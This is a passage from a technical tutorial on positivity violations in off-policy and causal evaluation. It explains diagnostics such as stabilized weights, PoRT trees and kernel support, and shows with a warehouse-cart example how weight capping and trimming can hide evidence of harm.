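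A fitted model can also hide a gap in the log by smoothing the estimates. Because thousands of carts carried on elsewhere on the ramp, the model may estimate a moderate probability of carrying on at the edge, where the true probability is 0. Porter also points out that a plot of probabilities does not measure how far off the final estimate will be.

The same probabilities can be turned into weights. Epidemiologists often use a *stabilized weight*:

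stabilized weight = overall probability of the action taken / probability of that action in that state.

These weights average 1 if overlap holds and the model is right. Within each state, each action occurs with the probability in its weight's denominator, so averaging cancels the denominators and leaves the overall probabilities of the actions, which add up to 1. If an action never occurs in some state, its overall probability is missing from that sum and the average falls below 1. In the dairy study, the average was 1.002 and the largest weight was 2.032. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, treats an average far from 1 as a warning and advises checking each time point separately.

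Importance weights should average 1 for the same reason. For a cart that always goes fast with no operator, the 180 clean runs have a weight of 50 and all the others have a weight of 0, so the average is 180 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.9. The missing 0.1 is the share of the policy's runs that would continue at the edge. Chance alone moves the average by about 0.07 in a log of this size, so 0.9 is only weak evidence of a gap. In a log of a million runs, the same average would be clear evidence. Dividing by the sum of the weights forces the average to 1, which removes this evidence.

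The average is much less sensitive to rare dangers. If only one fast cart in a thousand slid to the edge, the average would be 0.999, and the warehouse would need about 200 million runs to distinguish that from 1. The average can also barely change while individual weights grow. In a study of bone-cancer patients, *Causal effect of chemotherapy received dose intensity on survival outcome*, a more flexible model of treatment lowered the average stabilized weight only from 0.988 to 0.969 but raised the largest from 5.2 to 7.0.

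Large weights are a useful sign that a log contains few examples of an action, but they disappear when it contains none. Suppose that ten of 1,000 patients of one type went untreated. Each of the ten gets an unstabilized weight of about 100. If only one went untreated, that patient gets a weight of about 1,000. If none did, nobody has a large weight, and the estimate may look steadier even though its bias has grown. Porter describes this shift from high variance to hidden bias, and Smit and colleagues accordingly recommend inspecting weights to detect violations but not to rule them out.

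### Simulating the bias

An analyst who has found a gap will want to know how much it distorts the answer. Wang, Petersen and colleagues (2006), in *Diagnosing Bias in the Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighted Estimator*, introduced a simulation for this purpose, and Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, explored it further. It is a *parametric bootstrap*, and it works as follows:

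1. Fit one model of how people chose treatments and another of how outcomes depend on the treatment and the situation.
2. Treat both models as the truth and calculate the effect of the treatment in this artificial world.
3. Generate many artificial datasets of the same size as the original. Draw the situations from the real records, and the treatments and outcomes from the models.
4. Apply the planned estimator to each dataset. Its average error is the estimated bias.

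Porter suggests treating the result as a warning if the bias is as large as the estimate's standard error, or if correcting for it would change the conclusion. But Porter warns against making the correction, because the estimated bias is optimistic by design. The artificial data come from the same models that the estimator then fits, so the simulation leaves out the errors that arise when real data don't follow those models. If the outcome model also omits a variable that caused the gap, the artificial data won't show the gap's full effect.

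In one of Porter's simulations, treatment probabilities went as low as 0.001 and the true effect was 1. The weighted estimator's bias was 0.54, and the bootstrap estimate of it averaged 0.42, or 78 percent of the actual bias. Even so, the estimated bias exceeded the standard error in all ten samples Porter examined. In a harder simulation, where treatment almost coincided with another variable, the bootstrap estimate was only 35 percent of the weighted estimator's bias. When a program chose the models' variables, the bootstrap estimate was 30 percent of the bias, and it rose to 61 percent when Porter forced the outcome model to include the estimated probability of treatment.

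Porter also applied the method to 401 cases in which HIV patients began treatment with a new drug, to estimate how two viral mutations affected the response. The method gave no warning about the first mutation, which was present in 25 percent of the cases. The second was present in 1 percent, or about four cases, yet one estimator gave an apparently precise effect of 2.85 with a standard error of 0.14. The bootstrap estimated the bias at −0.37, more than twice that standard error in size. Resampling the real records gave a standard error of 2.77, so the data contained almost no information about the second mutation's effect.

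For the cart, the bootstrap could get the direction of the bias wrong. The log contains no outcome for carrying on at the edge, so the analyst has to use the outcome model's prediction. If that prediction is 2, going fast without the operator is worth 2.0 in the artificial world, while the weighted estimate averages 1.8. The analyst would conclude that the estimate is too low by 0.2, when at the loading dock it is too high by 10.

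### Naming the group with no data

The bootstrap produces one number for the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which situations cause the problem. The PoRT algorithm (short for positivity regression trees) searches for them. A regression tree uses simple questions, such as whether a patient is over 70, to split the records into groups with different frequencies of treatment. PoRT grows a tree for each variable, then for each pair of variables, and so on up to a limit that the analyst sets. It reports any group that is large enough to matter and in which hardly anyone, or nearly everyone, received the treatment. It describes each group in terms that doctors can read directly, such as "men over 70".

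*The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) explains that the trees predict a frequency because a yes-or-no prediction can hide differences an analyst needs to see when checking overlap. If 3 percent of one group received a treatment and none of another did, the best yes-or-no prediction is "no" for both, so a tree built on such predictions might not separate them.

Chatton, Schomaker and colleagues (2025), in *Is checking for sequential positivity violations getting you down?*, extended the algorithm to sequences of decisions under the name sPoRT. They tried it on the records of 2,352 children with HIV in South Africa, Malawi and Zimbabwe. One of the rules they studied starts treatment once a child's count of CD4 immune cells falls below 750, or below 25 percent of white blood cells. At each visit, sPoRT took the untreated children who should have started under the rule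 and searched for groups in which almost none of them did. It found no such group in the first three months, two at six months and 13 at nine months. Four of them were:

| Visit | Group | Children | Started treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | At enrolment, CD4 count below 1,600 and CD4 share of at least 30% | 43 | 2.3% |
| Nine months | Current CD4 share of 20–25%; count of 900–1,225 at enrolment | 35 | 0% |
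| Nine months | Current CD4 share of 20–25%; at least average weight for age at enrolment | 29 | 0% |
| Nine months | Current CD4 share of at least 25%; count of 625–900 at enrolment | 50 | 2.0% |

The 2.3 percent in the top row is one child. Many of the groups consisted of fairly healthy children, so doctors may have put off treatment. Chatton and colleagues also consider small numbers and structural causes, such as conditions that kept some children from getting treatment at all, and stress that only knowledge of the setting can distinguish these explanations. The usual method of multiplying estimated probabilities across visits gave values from 0.0032 to 0.7152 for the same rule. The low values suggest gaps in the log but don't show which children are affected.

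sPoRT's results depend heavily on its settings. It found no violations when Chatton and colleagues pooled the visits instead of analysing each one separately. Pooling makes sense if doctors respond to a child's condition in the same way at every visit, but otherwise it can hide a gap at one of them. sPoRT can also miss gaps because it searches simpler trees first and drops any variable it flags from the more complicated ones. Chatton and colleagues therefore advise running it again after excluding a flagged group.

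For safety, the most important setting is probably the minimum group size the algorithm will report, which Chatton and colleagues set at 5 percent of the children in each analysis. A group too small to change an average effect much may still contain all the serious accidents. If an analyst pooled the cart's 10,000 decisions at the top of the ramp with the 20 at the edge, the edge would make up only 0.2 percent of the records, so the algorithm would skip it. The analyst can lower the minimum to zero and accept more false alarms, or analyze the decisions at the edge separately.

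### Counting the data near each prediction

So far the actions have been separate options, such as "treat" or "don't treat". Many are continuous, like a dose or a speed, and then almost no two records share exactly the same value. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, therefore measure how much data lies near each prediction that the question requires. For every record, their method keeps the situation and replaces the action with the one the target policy would choose. It then adds up the real records around that point:

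effective data points = sum over all logged records of k(distance from the point),

where k is a *kernel*, a function that is 1 for an identical record and shrinks towards 0 with distance. As a rule of thumb, a record counts half if it differs by one standard deviation in one feature of the situation, or by half a standard deviation in the action.

Ring and Schomaker applied this to 58 children who took the HIV drug efavirenz. They asked how often treatment would fail if the concentration in the blood midway between daily doses were 1 mg per litre. Only four children had fewer than four effective data points, and three of those had not kept to the treatment plan. But when the researchers also distinguished children by how quickly their bodies break down the drug, slow metabolisers had almost no support, because their concentration cannot fall that low if they take the drug as the trial prescribed.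 Adding this variable revealed what looks like a structural violation. Since the method never uses outcomes, researchers can revise their question without the results influencing the revision.

The weak point is the choice of kernel, which is a judgment about how far data from one situation applies to another. In Ring and Schomaker's example, data on someone a centimetre taller is good evidence about how height affects success in job interviews, but may be no evidence about who can walk through a low door without bending. The edge of the ramp is like the low door. The prediction for carrying on at the edge has 90 effective data points if the analyst counts each of the 180 clean fast runs as half a record, and none if the analyst rules out any comparison between the edge and the rest of the ramp.

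The count also becomes too low when there are many variables, since a patient who matches on 99 of them and differs on one may add nothing to it. It can be too high when the nearby records all lie on one side of the point, because they count as much as records spread evenly around it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simpler score for offline reinforcement learning, the average distance from a proposed action to the nearest logged actions. It advises analysts to account for the state too when using such a score on real systems. A score based on actions alone would show strong support for carrying on at the edge, because so many carts carried on elsewhere.

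### Missing actions and missing states

All of these checks can be run at each step of a sequence. The ones that work on recorded situations would find that no cart in the log kept going at the edge. But these detect only actions missing from recorded situations, so they would not detect that the log has no example of a cart tilting with one wheel over the drop.

A model of action probabilities can make a missing state look normal. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) notes that a situation can have an action probability well away from 0 and 1 and still lie outside the data. For example, a model fitted to level carts will return some probability of braking for a cart tilted by 20 degrees, and that probability may look ordinary. The paper's definition of overlap therefore also requires the situation to fall inside a *minimum-volume set*, the smallest region containing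 a chosen share of the records. With a share of 99 percent, this region would probably exclude both the edge and the tilted cart. That is cautious, but it doesn't show which situations outside the region the policy would enter.

The log may also record only sensor readings, not the underlying state. For such logs, *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) separates coverage of actions from coverage of hidden states. The behavior policy must give every action a reasonable probability, the recorded histories must span the hidden states, and what happens next must differ enough between those states to tell them apart. If the cart's brakes were never hot while the warehouse was logging, the log could cover every action and still fail to cover the hidden states.

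Missing states can often be detected from the states in the log, because a policy has to reach them from somewhere. If it reaches them by an action that the log lacks, as the cart does at the edge, a check for missing actions will find the state where it takes that action. Ring and Schomaker's data show how support disappears after such a point. They compared a plan that held the concentration at 1 for four successive measurements with a plan that spiked to 10 at the third. Most children had some support throughout under the steady plan, but under the other plan there was almost no support from the spike onwards.

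A policy can also reach a state that isn't in the log by taking an action that is, either because the action has a rare outcome that hasn't happened yet or because conditions have changed. Checking the log for missing actions would not reveal this kind of gap. For example, if one in a thousand fast carts spun round on the ramp, there would be an 82 percent chance that none of the log's 200 fast runs included a spin.

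### Searching for states that no record contains

The ratio d_π / d_log, which compares how often the target policy and the log visit each combination of state and action, would be infinite for a state missing from the log. Calculating it requires knowing where the target policy would go. The analyst can estimate this by fitting a model of how each situation leads to the next and running the policy in that model (a *rollout*). *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes how to train a classifier at each step to tell the logged combinations from the simulated ones. With equal numbers of both, if the classifier gives a combination a probability c of being simulated, the ratio is about c / (1 − c). Going fast at the top of the ramp has a ratio of 50, which corresponds to c = 0.98. Values of c very close to 1 mark combinations that the policy visits and the log lacks.

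The survey also suggests mapping the combinations that the new policy would visit and those that the behavior policy visited, then looking for regions that appear only in the first set. If these regions are large and matter for the reward, then according to the survey, either a pessimistic learner will be too conservative or analysts should not try to improve on the behavior policy at all.

Rollouts are least reliable in the states missing from the log, which are the ones the analyst is trying to find. In a model fitted to the cart's log, a cart that carries on at the edge would probably keep rolling, as carts did everywhere else. The classifier would flag the decision to carry on, but no simulated cart would ever tilt. The sepsis model that Ji and colleagues examined had this sort of fault, since it simulated unrealistic discharges of patients still on a vasopressor. *Model Selection for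 Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) tested evaluation methods on mixtures of data from the target policy and from another source. Most did worse as the target policy's share fell towards zero, and an analyst searching for missing states has no data from the target policy.

A novelty score measures how much a situation differs from those in the log, and it doesn't require a simulator. *Harnessing the power of virtual (digital) twins* uses an *isolation forest* to check whether patients at two hospitals are similar enough to compare. This algorithm repeatedly splits the records at random and treats a record as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. However, the standard version only places splits within the range of the recorded values, so it cannot split on a tilt sensor that read 0 in every run. A cart tilted by 20 degrees could therefore get an ordinary score.

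*Leverage*, another measure in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, would detect that case. It is high when a prediction depends on a direction in which the data hardly vary. In the version used with ridge regression, a method that shrinks large coefficients using a penalty λ, no logged record can score above 1. If a new situation differs from the log only in having a tilt of t, the tilt adds t²/λ to its score, or 400 for 20 degrees and a penalty of 1. This works only if the cart has a tilt sensor and the analyst includes its readings.

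Both scores rate a situation that someone supplies, so neither produces a list of situations to worry about. They may be more useful as alarms during operation, if they go off early enough. If a cart first looks unusual when its wheel is over the drop, it is already in an infeasible state.

People can name hazards that no record contains. Anyone who walks to the end of the ramp can see whether there is a drop, and the operator can explain what the stop button is meant to prevent. An analyst can then list these hazards and run the checks above on each one. It is harder to know what the list leaves out, but two people can roughly estimate how many hazards are missing by writing separate lists. Suppose one person names 12 hazards, the other names 10, and six appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's hazards, so the second list may contain about half of all hazards,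 which would put the total at about 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because colleagues tend to overlook the same things.

The reliability of these searches is hard to measure because a proper test would need the missing states. Porter could measure the bootstrap's accuracy only because the simulations had a known answer. An analyst can run a similar test by deleting a known region from the log, such as the 20 visits to the edge, and checking whether the method flags it as a gap. Success would be encouraging, but a region the behavior policy visited is likely easier to find than one it never came near.

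Finding a gap does not supply the missing data. *DOLCE* (2025) observes that the common remedies usually change the population under study or avoid firm claims about the cases without data, so they are little help to someone who wants to judge those cases.

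## What happens to estimates of harm when extreme weights are trimmed?

When a few records have very large weights, an estimate can depend almost entirely on them. Analysts usually lower those weights or drop the records, which makes the estimate steadier. But the largest weights belong to actions that the behavior policy rarely took, and careful operators rarely take an action where it is dangerous. Trimming can therefore remove much of the log's evidence of harm.

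### What each adjustment does

The *propensity score*, e(x), is the probability that a patient in situation x receives a treatment. With inverse probability weights, a treated patient with a propensity score of 0.01 counts as 100 people.

*Capping* lowers every weight above a limit M to M. *Trimming* drops every record whose propensity score is below a threshold α or above 1 − α. *Overlap weights* set each patient's weight to the probability of the treatment they did not receive. Many papers call capping "truncation", and *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* (Lee, Lessler and Stuart, 2011) calls it "trimming".

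| Method | Weight if treated | Weight if untreated | Population described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weights | 1/e(x) | 1/(1 − e(x)) | Everyone |
| Capping | The same, but at most M | The same, but at most M | Everyone, with some bias |
| Trimming | 1/e(x) if α < e(x) < 1 − α, otherwise 0 | 1/(1 − e(x)) if α < e(x) < 1 − α, otherwise 0 | Only people with scores between α and 1 − α |
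| Overlap weights | 1 − e(x) | e(x) | Everyone, in proportion to e(x)(1 − e(x)) |

The product e(x)(1 − e(x)), where e(x) is the propensity score, is largest, at 0.25, when the score is 0.5. At a score of 0.01 it is 0.0099, so people with that score count about 1/25 as much. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* that the resulting estimate describes patients who could plausibly have received either treatment, and that it matches the effect for everyone in a randomized trial that assigns half the patients to each treatment. The estimate can differ from the effect for everyone when overlap is poor and the treatment helps some people more than others.

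Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, call the difference between capping and trimming "extremely important". Capping still estimates the effect in the original population, with some bias, while trimming estimates the effect in a different population. Capping can also make the treated and untreated groups less alike. With a cap of 10, patients with a propensity score of 0.01 count at a tenth of their true number in the treated average but at their full number in the untreated average. Trapezoidal weights, which Liu and colleagues also list, avoid this mismatch by multiplying both weights by the same factor, the smaller of 1 and K × min(e(x), 1 − e(x)), where e(x) is the propensity score and K is a chosen constant above 1.

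### Why analysts accept the bias

An estimate's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. If one patient has a weight of 1,000, the estimate can vary widely depending on what happened to that patient. Capping the weight may remove most of that variance while adding only a little bias.

Lee and colleagues note that capping was common in survey sampling before researchers studied it closely for propensity scores. In epidemiology, a standard reference on capping is a 2008 paper by Cole and Hernán about constructing weights. Spreafico cites that paper among the sources for the usual practice, which sets weights below the 1st percentile or above the 99th to the values at those percentiles, or uses a narrower range such as the 5th to the 95th. Narrowing the range all the way to the 50th percentile would give every record the same weight and remove the adjustment for differences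 between patients.

Lee and colleagues tested how much capping weights helps by simulating 1,000 datasets of 500 people for each of three scenarios, with ten background variables and a true effect of −0.4. They estimated propensity scores in four ways, weighted the untreated people to resemble the treated ones, and capped the weights at every percentile from the 99th to the 50th.

In the most complicated scenario, a simple logistic regression left out interactions and curved relationships that affected treatment. Without a cap on the weights, its estimate was off by 30.3 percent on average. Capping the weights at the 87th percentile reduced this to 6.5 percent and lowered the standard error from 0.102 to 0.080. Boosted trees, a flexible method that combines many small decision trees, did about as well without a cap as the regression did with one, and capping never reduced their bias. Lee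 and colleagues conclude that the large weights came mostly from a wrong model of treatment, and that analysts should fix the model directly.

The best cap also varied by scenario. For logistic regression, it was the 95th percentile in one and the 87th in another, and trimming more than that increased the bias. Lee and colleagues could find these caps only because they knew the true effect. They warn that without guidance on where to set the cap, an analyst could choose one to get a desired result.

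*Data-adaptive selection of the truncation level for Inverse-Probability-of-Treatment-Weighted estimators* (Bembom and van der Laan, 2008) proposes a way to choose the cap from the data. In simulations, the method performed about as well as a benchmark that used knowledge of the true distribution. In a real analysis, it improved efficiency by an estimated 7 percent and made a previously nonsignificant result statistically significant. An automatic rule leaves analysts less room to choose a convenient answer, but readers of that analysis would still want to see both results.

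Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, compared limiting propensity scores to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, 0.01 and 0.99, or 0.05 and 0.95, which caps weights at 10,000, 100 or 20. They ran each setting 1,000 times with 500, 1,000 and 5,000 people, and 50 times with two million people to see which biases remained in a very large sample.

The limit of 100 never made estimates less accurate overall, and it consistently helped when the model of treatment was correct. The limit of 20 often helped too, particularly in small samples. But in some settings it added a bias that remained with two million people, even with a correct model of treatment. That bias was already raising the total error at 5,000 people. More data reduces variance but not the bias from a fixed limit, so a limit that is sensible for a small log can be harmful for a large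 one. Analysts can raise the limit as the log grows so that the bias disappears, but Liu and colleagues point out that this works only for violations due to chance, not for structural ones.

### The same cap on reward and on harm

Lee et al. and Zhang et al. measured errors in the average effect on a continuous score, where an error in either direction is equally bad. But in safety work, underestimating harm is usually much worse than overestimating it.

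Consider the cart policy that always goes fast, with the operator still at the edge. Each of the 200 fast runs has a weight of 50. Suppose an analyst caps the weights at 10. The estimated reward falls from 1.8 to

10 × (180 × 2 + 20 × 0) / 10,000 = 0.36.

This looks cautious. Going slowly is worth 1, so the analyst would now recommend that. But the same cap also changes the estimated share of runs that reach the edge, from 50 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.10 to

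10 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.02.

If the company's safety rule allowed at most 5 percent of runs to reach the edge, the policy would fail without the cap and pass with it. The capped estimate would also look more reliable, because its standard error is about 0.0045, compared with 0.022 without the cap. A conventional 95 percent interval would run from about 0.011 to 0.029, far below the correct figure of 0.10.

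The general rule follows from the arithmetic. If w is a record's weight and Y is any quantity that is never negative, capping changes the average estimate by

−E[max(w − M, 0) × Y],

which is zero or less. Capping therefore pulls every nonnegative quantity towards zero. For a reward this is conservative, because the policy looks worse than it is. For a cost it is the opposite, because the policy looks safer than it is. An analyst who uses one set of capped weights to check that a policy has a high reward and a low cost is applying a strict test to the reward and a lenient one to the cost.

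Capping the weights shrinks penalties as well as gains, so a designer who records harm as a large negative reward can't assume that capping is conservative. If one of the 200 fast runs had ended in a fall, with a reward of −100, that fall would lower the estimated reward by 0.5 with a weight of 50 but only by 0.1 with the weight capped at 10.

Counting safe runs instead of harmful ones reverses the bias. With the same cap, the estimated share of fast runs that avoid the edge is 10 × 180 / 10,000 = 0.18, so up to 0.82 might reach it. Together, the two capped estimates put the share that reaches the edge between 0.02 and 0.82. This range accounts for the uncertainty the cap introduces, and it contains 0.10, but it is too wide to be of much use.

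None of this helps estimate how many falls would happen without the operator. The log has no runs that continue after reaching the edge, so the estimate is zero with any cap or without one.

### When dividing by the sum of the weights helps

For the cart, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs removes the effect of the cap, because the cap lowered all the fast runs' weights by the same factor and the division cancels that factor. The capped weights add up to 200 × 10 = 2,000, so the estimated reward is 3,600/2,000 = 1.8 and the estimated share reaching the edge is 200/2,000 = 0.10.

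It would not cancel if some weights fell by more than others. Suppose the controller did take the load into account, contrary to the original assumption. Half of the 10,000 carts were light and half were heavy. The controller sent 180 of the 5,000 light carts down fast, and none slid. It sent 20 of the 5,000 heavy carts down fast, and all of them slid to the edge. The log's totals for each speed and outcome are the same as before, but a policy that always goes fast would now send half of all carts to the edge.

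The weights are 5,000/180 = 27.8 for a fast light cart and 5,000/20 = 250 for a fast heavy cart. The effective sample size is only 72, so an analyst might well want to cap the weights. Capping them at 10 raises the effective sample size to 200 by making all the weights equal, but it also discards the information that heavy carts are half of the traffic.

| Estimate for always going fast, with the operator at the edge | Reward per run | Share reaching the edge |
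|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Capped at 10 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Capped at 10, divided by the sum of the weights | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed at α = 0.01 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Overlap weights | 1.8 | 0.10 |

Dividing by the sum of the capped weights makes the reward estimate too high here and leaves the harm estimate too low, so the reward estimate is no longer conservative. The direction of the error after division depends on whether the capped records had worse outcomes than the rest. They probably did if the behavior policy was careful, because it took the action least often where the action was most dangerous.

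In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that the division often made plain inverse probability weighting more biased and less accurate, but never worsened a method that combined the weights with a model of outcomes.

Spreafico's simulations show how badly capping weights can distort an estimate of harm when sick people rarely go untreated. Each simulated dataset follows HIV patients over 40 intervals, and treatment can begin at a check-up every fifth interval. The case Spreafico examines most closely has 500 patients, 90 percent of whom start treatment automatically if their CD4 count is below 400. The other 10 percent may or may not start. Sick patients who stay untreated are therefore rare and have large weights, and their outcomes show what happens without treatment.

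The table gives averages over 1,000 datasets. The risks follow from the average coefficients that Spreafico reports.

| Capping | Risk of death in the first interval without treatment | Immediate effect of treatment on the log odds of death | Typical error in that effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 4.7% | −1.50 | – |
| None | 3.9% | −1.82 | 0.97 |
| 1st to 99th percentile | 2.9% | −1.24 | 0.64 |
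| 5th to 95th percentile | 1.3% | −0.27 | 1.32 |

The mild cap reduced the typical error in the treatment effect by about a third, but the stronger cap made the error larger than it was with no cap. Under the stronger cap, treatment appeared to initially cut the odds of death by 24 percent, when the true figure is 78 percent. The estimated risk without treatment also fell each time the cap was tightened, and in the worst settings patients who were never treated appeared to survive better than those who always were.

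Spreafico fitted these estimates by weighted regression, which depends only on the relative sizes of the weights and so already gives the same protection as dividing by the sum of the weights. The distortion remained because the cap lowered the weights of untreated sick patients more than those of other patients.

### Dropping the hazard

Trimming has a different problem, because it can exclude a hazard from what is being estimated. A common rule, which Liu and colleagues trace to Crump and colleagues, keeps only records with a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9. In the original cart example, every run starts in the same state and has a 0.02 probability of going fast, so the rule would drop all 10,000 runs, including the slow ones. Liu and colleagues generally consider thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2, and any of these would also drop every run.

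An analyst will notice if trimming removes all the data, but may not notice if it removes only some. In the example with light and heavy loads, a threshold of 0.01 keeps the light carts, whose probability of going fast is 0.036, and drops the heavy ones, whose probability is 0.004. The analyst then finds that fast carts always arrive and never reach the edge. This is true of light carts, and a report that limited the finding to them would be correct. But someone could wrongly apply it to all carts, half of which are heavy.

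Trimming discards the cases on which the log has the least data. Some are harmless oddities, but many will be hazards if the behavior policy was avoiding danger. The more careful that policy was, the more extreme the probabilities become, and the more of the danger trimming removes from the estimate of harm.

Overlap weights have the same effect without a visible cut-off. In the example with two loads, heavy carts make up half of the traffic but only about 10 percent of the overlap-weighted population, so the estimated share reaching the edge is 0.10 instead of 0.50. Every cart stops at the edge, so e(x)(1 − e(x)) is zero there and the edge gets no weight.

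This emphasis is reasonable for many medical questions. Lu and colleagues argue that evidence about two treatments is most useful for patients whose doctors could choose either. Overlap weights also give the smallest variance in large samples within a large class of weighting methods. But a learned policy may depart from practice where all doctors agree. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Those patients would have overlap weights near zero, so an estimate could look good while leaving out the policies' worst advice.

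Lu and colleagues suggest comparing the estimate for the overlap population with the estimate for everyone, and looking closely at the lack of overlap if the two differ greatly. This would work in the cart example with two loads, where the estimates are 0.10 and 0.50. It can't work for a structural violation, because then the estimate for everyone leaves out the same cases.

### Asking about a smaller change

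Another approach is to choose a question the log can answer and state it openly. Instead of asking what would happen if every cart went fast, an analyst can ask what would happen if carts went fast somewhat more often than they do now. In 2019 Kennedy proposed a version of this called an *incremental propensity score intervention*. It multiplies the odds of an action by a chosen number δ, so that the probability changes from e(x) to

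q(x) = δ × e(x) / (δ × e(x) + 1 − e(x)).

If δ is 5, the cart's probability of going fast rises from 0.02 to 0.093. Each fast run gets a weight of 0.093/0.02, or about 4.6, and each slow run gets about 0.93. The estimated reward is 1.07 per run with the operator at the edge, and about 0.9 percent of runs reach the edge, up from 0.2 percent. The effective sample size is about 7,900, but the estimate for the edge is still based on 20 runs.

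For δ above 1, no single decision can have a weight above δ, so the analyst doesn't need a cap. The method also requires no overlap assumption, since an action with probability zero keeps probability zero whatever δ is. The cart would still always stop at the edge. The estimate therefore applies to a warehouse that keeps its operator, so it can't support a decision to remove the operator.

*Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2023) builds a learning method on this idea. The method learns a separate shift for each kind of individual, so it could make light carts go fast more often and heavy carts less often. It doesn't need the positivity assumption because it considers only policies that never take an action the log lacks. It still assumes no unrecorded confounding.

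For continuous actions such as speeds and doses, a *modified treatment policy* plays a similar role. It adjusts the action actually taken, for example by making every cart 5 percent slower. The log must contain examples of the slightly lower speed in similar situations, which is a much weaker requirement than having examples of every speed in every situation.

A careful operator could raise δ in small steps and collect new records after each one. But a large δ would bring back the extreme weights. With δ at 1,000, the cart would go fast 95 percent of the time and the weights of fast runs would be back near 48. The limit on the weights also grows exponentially with the number of decisions, a problem known as the curse of horizon. For ten decisions with δ at 5, the limit is 5 to the power 10, or nearly ten million.

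*DOLCE* keeps the original question but looks for overlap at an earlier moment. Nobody has seen a cart carry on from the edge, but 90 percent of the carts that started down the ramp fast carried on to the bottom. The method uses those runs to correct a model's predictions. The correction is right on average if the model's error for an action depends only on the earlier situation and not on the current one. For the cart, this means assuming that the model is no more wrong about carrying on at the edge than about carrying on elsewhere, but the company needs to find out whether that is true.

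### Bounding what trimming removed

An analyst can instead ask how strong such an assumption has to be before the conclusion holds. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, do this for trimmed estimates. They write the average effect for everyone as

τ = τ₊ + τ₋,

where τ₊ is the contribution of the people who remain after trimming and τ₋ is the contribution of the people whom trimming removed. Ordinary practice estimates τ₊ and ignores τ₋. Ma and colleagues put limits on τ₋ by assuming that outcomes cannot change too abruptly between similar situations. If f(x, a) is the expected outcome of action a in situation x, they require

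|f(x, a) − f(x′, a)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for any two situations x and x′. A small L means that outcomes vary smoothly, so a nearby record is good evidence. A large L allows sharp changes. The analysis has four steps:

1. Choose a trimming threshold and calculate a standard confidence interval for τ₊.
2. Choose a value of L. Fill in each missing outcome in the trimmed region from records of the same action, starting with the nearest, and widen the interval for τ₋ by the largest bias that L allows.
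3. Add the lower ends of the two intervals together, and the upper ends, to get an interval for the whole effect. Each interval needs 97.5 percent confidence if the total is to have 95 percent.
4. Raise L until the conclusion no longer holds, and judge whether outcomes could really change that sharply.

For the last step, Ma and colleagues compare L with the slopes of a fitted model in the region that has good overlap. In their simulation, the 80th percentile of those slopes corresponded to an L of about 5 and the 95th to about 14. The intervals for τ₋ were reliable at an L of 14 but could be too narrow at smaller values. The ordinary trimmed interval contained the true effect less often as the region without overlap grew. Ma and colleagues had set the trimming threshold by a common rule that picks the threshold with the shortest interval, so the rule favored intervals that looked more precise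 than they were.

They also tested the method on data from a 1988–89 Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people bonuses for finding work. Because the experiment was randomized, they could calculate the true difference between two of its groups in a sample of 539 people. It was −0.2 on a logarithmic scale, or about 18 percent less time out of work. They then simulated logs in which people with unusually large or small estimated effects almost always got the same treatment. As overlap worsened, the trimmed interval stopped containing −0.2, but the interval for τ₋ contained the missing contribution, even with L at the 80th percentile of the slopes. This test resembles a careful operator's log because the people with little overlap were also those for whom the treatment made an unusual difference.

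The same reasoning gives a useful number for the cart. Suppose the nearest logged position from which a fast cart carried on is one metre from the edge, and that carts carrying on from there earned 2. If the reward can change by at most L per metre, carrying on at the edge is worth at least 2 − L. One fast cart in ten gets there, so going fast without the operator is worth at least

1.8 + 0.1 × (2 − L) = 2 − 0.1L.

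This is better than going slowly as long as L is below 10. The company would then have to decide whether the reward could fall by more than 10 within that metre.

The log is a poor guide to choosing L. Every fast cart that carried on earned 2, so the slope in the logged region is zero, and an L of 10 would look extremely generous. At the loading dock, the reward falls from 2 to −100 within a metre, which requires an L of 102. Calibrating L from the region with good overlap works when the rest of the world is about as smooth as that region. Many safety limits exist because conditions change suddenly beyond them, so someone who knows the site has to set L with that in mind.

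## What can be said about harm the log cannot measure?

A log may contain no accidents because people took a risk many times and nothing went wrong, or because nobody took it. If people took the risk safely many times, those attempts put an upper limit on how common the harm can be. If nobody took it, any limit has to come from an assumption about outcomes that nobody has observed.

### Many trials without an accident

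Suppose each trial has the same probability r of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all pass safely is (1 − r)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of r at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is called the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for samples of more than 30. With 20 trials, the rule gives 0.15, while the exact bound is 0.139. Replacing the 3 with 4.6 gives 99 percent confidence, and replacing it with 6.9 gives 99.9 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that the choice of confidence level may matter in small early trials of a treatment.

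The cart's log has 10,000 runs and no falls, so with the present controller and operator, at most about 0.03 percent of runs end in a fall. But n must count only trials of the behavior being evaluated. Only 200 runs were fast, so for a policy that always goes fast with the operator in place, the bound is 1.5 percent. That is 50 times as high, which matches the importance weight of a fast run. No cart has kept going after reaching the edge, so n is 0 there and the rule gives no bound.

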